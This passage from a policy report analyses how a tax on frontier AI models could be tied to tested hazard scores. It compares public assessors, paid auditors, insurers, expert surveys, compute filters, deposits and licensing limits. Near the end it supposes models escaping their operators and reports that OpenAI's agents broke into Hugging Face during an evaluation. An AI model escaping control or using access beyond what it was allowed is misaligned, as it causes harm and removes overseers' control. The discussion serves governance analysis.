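Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding comparisons are compatible because Transformer's count of American funding includes a $10 million loan spread over two years.

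The centre's yearly appropriation would pay for one assessment at the $8 million assumed in an earlier example. A House bill would raise the appropriation to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount would pay for 12 assessments and leave almost nothing for research. A levy could cover the cost, since one model scoring 80 would owe $400 million under the linear schedule. But the assessor should get a fixed budget, because a share of the tax would give it a reason to assign high scores.

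Money wouldn't make the American centre independent. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The centre stopped publishing its model assessments in June. By November it had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and prominence.

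Political influence would be a much worse problem for a tax than it is for safety advice. An official who could move a score by five points could give a favoured company $50 million a year or take the same amount from one the president disliked. An assessor would need published methods, a fixed term for its director, and legal protection from instructions about particular companies. The House bill would write the centre's role into law, which Transformer says would help to protect it from politics. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth.

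The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand access to models and appoint outside experts to evaluate them. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice. These powers don't include a power to tax, and they are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how well the office will use them.

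### Whether an institute would lose its access

Developers have reasons to cooperate with the British institute. Its testers find flaws at no charge, and a developer can mention the tests when it releases a model. Suppose these benefits are worth $15 million a year to a developer. If deeper access would also raise the model's measured score by two points, the linear levy would cost the developer another $20 million, and the developer would be better off keeping the testers out.

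Few developers would refuse outright to cooperate, because refusing would look bad and could alarm customers. More likely, they would become less helpful. Staff who now suggest a better prompt or mention a strange result might answer only the questions they had to. A legal right of access can force a company to hand over a model, but it can't make engineers volunteer what they suspect about it.

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by separating learning from enforcement. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes names before passing on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, doesn't run the system. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes an AI incident database on the same model.

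A government could likewise create one institute for taxable tests and leave another to do voluntary research, but both would compete for the same few specialists. A cheaper arrangement would keep one institute but limit the levy to a fixed set of compulsory tests, with the temporary protection described earlier for anything a developer volunteers. Developers may not trust that protection, though, if the same people run both kinds of test. An institute that now depends on voluntary access would probably lose some of it by setting a tax, so it shouldn't take on the job until it has a legal right of access to the models.

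### Auditors paid by developers

Private auditors could expand faster than a government institute, and legislators have begun to regulate them. California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The law was signed on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January.

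A companion law on registering AI auditors, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), passed on the same day. A 2025 version would have let the public report misconduct by auditors. The state agency in charge expected the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The scheme could therefore cost one state about as much as the federal government spends on its whole testing centre.

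Federal proposals go further. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make developers of the most advanced models submit to outside review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Under the bill, the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose work didn't "hold up in the field", as Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this approach, puts it. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go undetected for years. Surprise retests by a public institute would expose it sooner.

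Anthropic's draft bill relies on a registry of evaluators at the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results, and an evaluator that found an imminent threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. As with the hydrogen verifiers, separating the fee from the results removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but a developer could still reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again.

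Credit rating agencies show how much it can matter who pays the assessor. They rate how likely borrowers are to repay, and since the 1970s the borrowers have paid for most ratings. Moody's began charging them in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those years, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's on average, but the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged borrowers too. The conflict of interest was worse for mortgage securities, because a few investment banks brought the agencies a lot of business and could take it elsewhere. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

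The agencies also used poor models of the housing market, so the fees don't explain all of these errors. Still, the comparison is worrying for a capability levy, because there are only a few frontier developers and losing one as a client could ruin a specialist auditor. Investors can also check a bond's rating against whether the bond is eventually repaid, but there may never be a similar check on a hazard score.

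A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make assessors more honest. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. In the experiment, officials assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A levy on AI models could use all three measures. Random assignment would work less well if only two or three firms could test for biological risk, but central payment and retests would still help.

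### Insurers

An insurer has more reason than an auditor to assess risk accurately, because it loses money if it charges too little, but most insurers don't want to insure AI. CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies by April 2026, and that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. A few insurers do sell AI cover. CFC added it to seven products in June, and Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool that it insures. But the new policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

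Insurers hesitate to cover AI risks mainly because they can't see which models their customers use, how they use them, or whether they have the safeguards they report. One failure in a popular model could also cause thousands of claims at once, so insurers couldn't rely on spreading risk across unrelated customers. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS thinks it still lacks a good way to verify customers' security.

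Even if an insurer were willing to cover a model, its premium would be a poor basis for the tax because it would reflect only the losses the insurer covers. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. The hypothetical model at the beginning of the report has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and a correct tax of $10 million. An insurer that pays at most $300 million would expect to lose $30,000 a year on that model, and a premium based on that loss would be 0.3 percent of the correct tax.

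Trout (2026) is more hopeful. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, he argues that insurers price catastrophes well when they know they are covering them, as with nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, while the latest government report at the time put it at 1 in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, although he did the research before joining.

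Nuclear insurers covered reactors, which changed slowly, whereas an AI developer may release several models in a year. Trout accepts that this is the real difficulty but argues that insurers can test AI systems cheaply, which nobody could do with a reactor. Insurers can test this way for many failures in ordinary use, but as the earlier sections showed, turning a test result into an estimate of catastrophic harm requires several guesses.

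He would like AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each company would pay for its rivals' disasters and so would have a reason to demand good safety practice from them. If the companies didn't do this voluntarily, the state could make catastrophe cover compulsory and have insurers provide it jointly. A mutual would know more than an outside insurer, but its members might agree to keep everyone's premiums low, so a mutual would be a poor choice to decide how much tax they owe.

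Insurers could be more useful in setting the tax rate than in scoring models. Every year the U.S. Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and makes insurers estimate its cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and the programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. It would help a legislature estimate how much damage an attack could do, but not how likely a particular model was to cause one.

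### A fee priced by a survey

Trout has also proposed a way to estimate the probability, as part of the compulsory public insurance plan mentioned at the start of the report. He expects AI to pose risks so large that no company could pay for the damage, which leaves developers with too little reason to prevent it. Under his plan, the government would promise to cover such losses, and every developer would have to pay a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk in a survey.

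The obvious problem is that the experts might be careless or dishonest, and nobody can wait for a catastrophe to see who was right. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It asks each expert for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Experts then earn

score = log(actual share giving the same answer ÷ average predicted share) + a bonus for accurate predictions.

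The average here is a geometric mean. The first part of the score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, whether or not they are the most common.

Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether a model's chance of causing a catastrophe each year is above or below 1 in 1,000. Forty answer "above" and predict that 35 percent of the group will do the same. The other 60 answer "below" and predict that 20 percent will answer "above." The geometric mean of the predictions for "above" is 25 percent, but 40 percent choose it, so those experts score log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47. The geometric mean for "below" is about 74 percent, but 60 percent choose it, so those experts score −0.20. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than the group predicted.

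This scoring method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high expects more agreement than a sceptic does, and so expects "high" to be a more common answer than the group predicts on average. A sceptic expects the same of "low". Each therefore expects to score best by telling the truth. The argument requires a fairly large group whose members start from similar assumptions and expect one another to be honest. If all the experts agreed in advance to give the same false answer, the method couldn't detect it.

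Surveying developers would draw on what they know about their own models, which is one of the plan's main attractions, but developers have a stake in the result. Suppose the fee is the average of 100 estimates of expected harm. A developer that privately estimates the harm at $400 million but answers zero will lower its fee by $4 million. To deter this, the scoring method would need a penalty of more than $4 million, and few independent academics would join a survey in which they could lose millions. The government could ignore each developer's answers about its own models, but the developer could still exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models to raise their fees.

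Trout would spend some of the money on safety research through Quadratic Financing, a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the state adds $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the state adds nothing. The scheme directs public money to research that several companies find useful, although a company could cheat by splitting its contribution among subsidiaries.

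A survey can take account of things that a capability test misses, such as how many people use a model and how carefully the company guards it. But honest experts can share a mistaken belief, as the forecasters of the novice laboratory trial seem to have done, and the Bayesian Truth Serum would have rewarded them for reporting it sincerely. A fee based on opinions would also be hard to appeal, because a developer could not point to a faulty task or a broken rule. No government appears to have set a compulsory charge of this size this way, so it would be safer to use surveys first as advice on the tax rate.

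### A possible division of the work

The best arrangement is probably close to that of the gas guzzler tax, but with a stronger public tester. A government institute would run the official tests, and the tax agency would send the bill and collect the money. Licensed auditors could run the short screening tests for adapted models. The institute would assign and pay them, and repeat some of their work. An independent panel like the one in the previous section would hear technical appeals, since under deposit insurance banks appeal to the agency that rated them, which is awkward. Insurers' loss estimates and expert surveys would help the legislature choose a rate, but neither would affect a particular model's score.

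The EU could set up most of this system, though not the tax itself, under its existing powers to inspect models. Britain and the United States would first have to give their institutes a legal right of access to models. The American centre would also need several times its present budget and independence from the White House before anyone could trust it to determine a tax bill of hundreds of millions of dollars.

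## Combining compute, capability and outright limits

Full assessments cost too much for any institute to test every model that developers release, so a capability levy needs a cheap way to choose which ones to test. Training compute would work for this, although it would be a poor basis for calculating the levy.

### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure such as compute can justify cheap requirements, such as notifying the government or running tests, but that expensive or permanent requirements need a better measure. Compute can also trigger some precautions, provided that developers may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. By this reasoning, regulators could use compute to choose which models to test, but should base a $250 million tax bill on the test results.

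Other regulators already use filters like this. Heim and Koessler give the example of the EPA, which starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does.

Lowering the compute filter catches more dangerous models but also wastes money on assessing harmless ones. Suppose that lowering it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP requires assessing 21 more models, of which one scores 45 and the rest score below 40. At $8 million each, the assessments would cost $168 million and identify $50 million of tax. Short screening tests for the smaller models would make the lower filter more affordable.

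A fixed filter also misses more models over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that improvements in language model algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 2 × 10²⁴ in two and a half years, well below a filter of 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to lower thresholds, but they note that compute also gets cheaper, so a low threshold would cover more and more small companies.

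Specialised biology models need a separate filter. Heim and Koessler report that tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for others. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good guide to these tools, since data quality matters much more. A levy could instead require a screening test for any model trained mainly on biological sequences.

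### The European presumption

The EU AI Act gives compute a stronger role. It presumes that a model is risky if its training compute passes a threshold, unless the developer proves otherwise.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. That total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to remeasure its compute each time.

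The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers can learn this before training starts because they allocate computing in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require that argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

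The Commission can also designate models, including ones below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the types of input and output. Heim and Koessler note that the number of users also counts. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

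Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict access to a model, in addition to its powers to inspect and fine. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. The requests for information did not imply that any company had broken the law. It isn't clear how many models the Commission has designated or whether any developer has rebutted the presumption.

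A levy could use the presumption, since the developer knows its model best and has the evidence. But relying on the developer's evidence would reward weak testing, so the assessor should still run its own tests.

Two other features of the European system would work badly in a tax. It defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but a levy needs a fixed scale. Otherwise a model could leave the category by falling behind its rivals, without becoming any less dangerous. The system also makes developers wait six months before asking for a reassessment. If the assessor wrongly put a model in the top tier, at $250 million a year, its developer would owe $125 million by then.

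### A deposit settled after testing

A presumption can also take the form of a deposit. The developer would pay an amount based on compute before training, and the state would refund any excess or collect any shortfall once the assessor had tested the finished model.

This example uses four new hypothetical models. The deposit is $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP and applies only to models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The tiered schedule sets the final bill at $50 million for capability scores from 40 to 60 and $250 million for scores above 60.

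| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Hazard score | Deposit ($ million) | Final bill ($ million) | Settlement ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁶ | 35 | 300 | 0 | Refund of 300 |
| B | 2 × 10²⁵ | 62 | 20 | 250 | Top-up of 230 |
| C | 1 × 10²⁶ | 57 | 100 | 50 | Refund of 50 |
| D | 5 × 10²⁴ | 45 | 0 | 0 (never assessed) | None |

A compute levy would have charged only the deposits, so A's developer would have paid 15 times as much as B's, although B is the more dangerous model. The settlement corrects this, but it can't correct the charge for D because nobody has tested that model. If someone did, D's developer would owe $50 million.

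The two developers now have opposite incentives about testing. A's developer wants a quick test, because each year of delay costs it $15 million in interest at 5 percent. B's developer wants no test at all. It would rather forfeit its $20 million deposit than pay a $250 million bill, so the law must make assessment compulsory and let the state collect the difference. B's developer also gains from delay, because it earns $11.5 million a year on the unpaid $230 million. The state could remove both effects of delay by paying interest on refunds and charging it on unpaid tax, starting from the date of the deposit.

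C's developer has less reason to want a test than the table suggests. As in the earlier example, measurement error raises the expected bill for a model with a true score of 57 to about $95 million. The average refund is therefore only $5 million, and because the developer also risks having to pay another $150 million, a cautious company might prefer to lose the deposit.

D's developer needs to prove only that it used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud companies can confirm that without seeing the model's design, as Heim and Koessler point out. But the filter creates a notch, because the developer of a model that scores 62 owes $250 million if training used slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP and nothing if it used slightly less. Distillation and more efficient methods would help developers stay just below the filter. The assessor should therefore be able to call in a model below the filter, as the Commission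 can. Rivals that pay the levy would have a good reason to report D.

The deposit could also strain honest developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in computing, which puts the cost of A's final training run at $210 million. Its developer would have to deposit another $300 million, only to turn out to owe no tax. Accepting a bank guarantee instead of cash would help.

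Raising the rate wouldn't solve the problem with B. The rate would have to be $12.5 million per 10²⁴ FLOP for B's deposit to cover its final bill, and A's deposit would then be $3.75 billion. It would be simpler to take the same $250 million deposit from every developer whose model is above the filter. A's developer would get all of it back, C's would get back $200 million and B's would get nothing. No developer would gain by avoiding the test, although each would still gain from a low score. But a small company just above the filter would need as large a guarantee as the biggest company.

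### Prices and limits

All these schemes put a price on danger. For the worst dangers, the state could instead set a limit that no developer may exceed. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method is better when a regulator doesn't know how much it costs companies to reduce harm.

Suppose a model would score 80 and the regulator wants it at 70. The regulator expects the cost of removing one more point to rise steadily, from nothing at 80 to $10 million at 70. A tax of $10 million a point and a limit of 70 would then both bring the score down to 70. But suppose every point turns out to cost $4 million more to remove than expected. Under the tax, the developer stops at 74, where removing another point costs as much as the tax. Under the limit, it has to continue to 70 and spends another $48 million.

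If each of those four points does $10 million of harm, the limit prevents $40 million of harm at a cost of $48 million, so the tax is better by $8 million. If the harm per point instead rises from $10 million at 70 to $26 million at 74, the four points do $72 million of harm, and the limit is better by $24 million. In general,

advantage of the tax = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²),

where σ is the typical error in the regulator's estimate of the cost of a point. The cost of removing another point rises by c with each point removed, and the harm from another point rises by b with each point added. In the example, σ is 4 and c is 1. With b at 0 the formula gives 8, and with b at 4 it gives −24.

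The regulator's uncertainty about harm doesn't appear in the formula because it causes the same loss under a tax or a limit, unless it is linked to the uncertainty about costs. This weakens the common argument that catastrophic risk shouldn't be taxed because nobody knows the right price. The regulator would need to know how much harm each point of measured capability does to set a limit too. A better argument for a limit is that harm may rise very steeply at some level of capability. For example, a model that can guide a novice through nine of the ten steps in making a weapon may add little danger, while one that can manage all ten may add a great deal. Cyber damage probably rises more gradually, since it is spread over many attacks of different sizes.

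A limit on dangerous capability would have to apply to each model separately. If governments instead issued a fixed number of tradable permits, as they often do for pollution, one developer could buy up the permits and build a single extremely dangerous model.

### When the bill comes too late

A tax may also come due too late to matter. Tax offices take months or years to collect what they are owed, while a model that escaped its operators could do serious damage in days. Nobody can enforce payment by halting an escaped model, and a thief who steals a model won't pay the tax.

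A developer expecting to owe $250 million a year will consider that before training starts, which this objection leaves out. The deposit helps because the developer must pay some of the money in advance. The assessor also learns from the deposit that a large model is coming.

However, expecting a tax won't help if the developer doesn't foresee what its model will be able to do. The tax may also be too small. Neither the top tier's $250 million nor the linear schedule's maximum of $600 million will stop a developer that expects to earn $5 billion a year from being first to a new capability. A much higher rate might, but only if the legislature recognised the danger beforehand.

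Faivre and Cen's warning that companies may treat the tax as a fee, or even a "moral license" to continue, also applies here. An economist would reply that a developer who can pay a tax equal to the expected harm and still make a profit should continue. That argument is reasonable for harms that a society can recover from and learn from, but much less convincing for an epidemic that kills millions, because the state would have no chance to correct a tax that was too low. Faivre and Cen also point out that leaving companies free to continue can be an advantage, because a ban is sometimes too strong. They see taxes as a complement to other rules.

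### A levy below and a limit above

One compromise is to tax the lower tiers and restrict the top one. For example, the tiered levy could apply up to a score of 80, above which a developer would need a licence to use or release the model. The licence could require strong security and vetted customers, and the state could refuse it if no safeguards seemed good enough. The levy would then cover dangers that a price can reasonably reflect, and developers couldn't exceed the limit just by paying more.

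The limit would create the largest notch in the system. Suppose a model scores 82, would earn $2 billion a year and has no prospect of a licence. If its developer hid two points, it would pay $250 million in tax and keep $1.75 billion. With a 20 percent chance of detection, deterring this would take a fine of $8.75 billion, compared with $1 billion at the boundary of 60. Few companies could pay that much, so prison terms or the loss of all licences might be more effective than fines.

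Measurement error also matters more here. With a 4-point standard error, a model whose true score is 76 has a 16 percent chance of scoring above 80 and needing a licence. A model whose true score is 84 has the same chance of avoiding one. Lowering the limit to 75 would reduce the second model's chance of avoiding a licence to about 1 percent, but the first model would then need one 60 percent of the time. If the harm above 80 could be catastrophic, the extra licensing is probably worth accepting, especially since a licence still lets the developer use the model under conditions. The lower limit would be harder to justify if it triggered an outright ban.

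The levy could also weaken the limit. A government that collects $250 million a year from each model just below 80 would lose that revenue whenever it tightened the limit and took such a model off the market. A separate body should therefore set the limit, and its budget shouldn't depend on the levy.

A limit on release alone wouldn't be enough, because models can do harm in internal use, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The licence would have to cover internal use too. Nobody can measure a model's score before training it, so the law could use compute to decide which training runs need a licence. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so the threshold could be, say, 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer would have to protect the weights from the start and pause training at intervals to test the model. It could relax the security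 if the model scored low.

This would still miss a model like B if its score were 85 instead of 62, because its training took only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first test after training would be the earliest chance to discover the danger. The law could require developers to keep every model that passes the filter isolated until its first test, which would be much less burdensome than a training licence.
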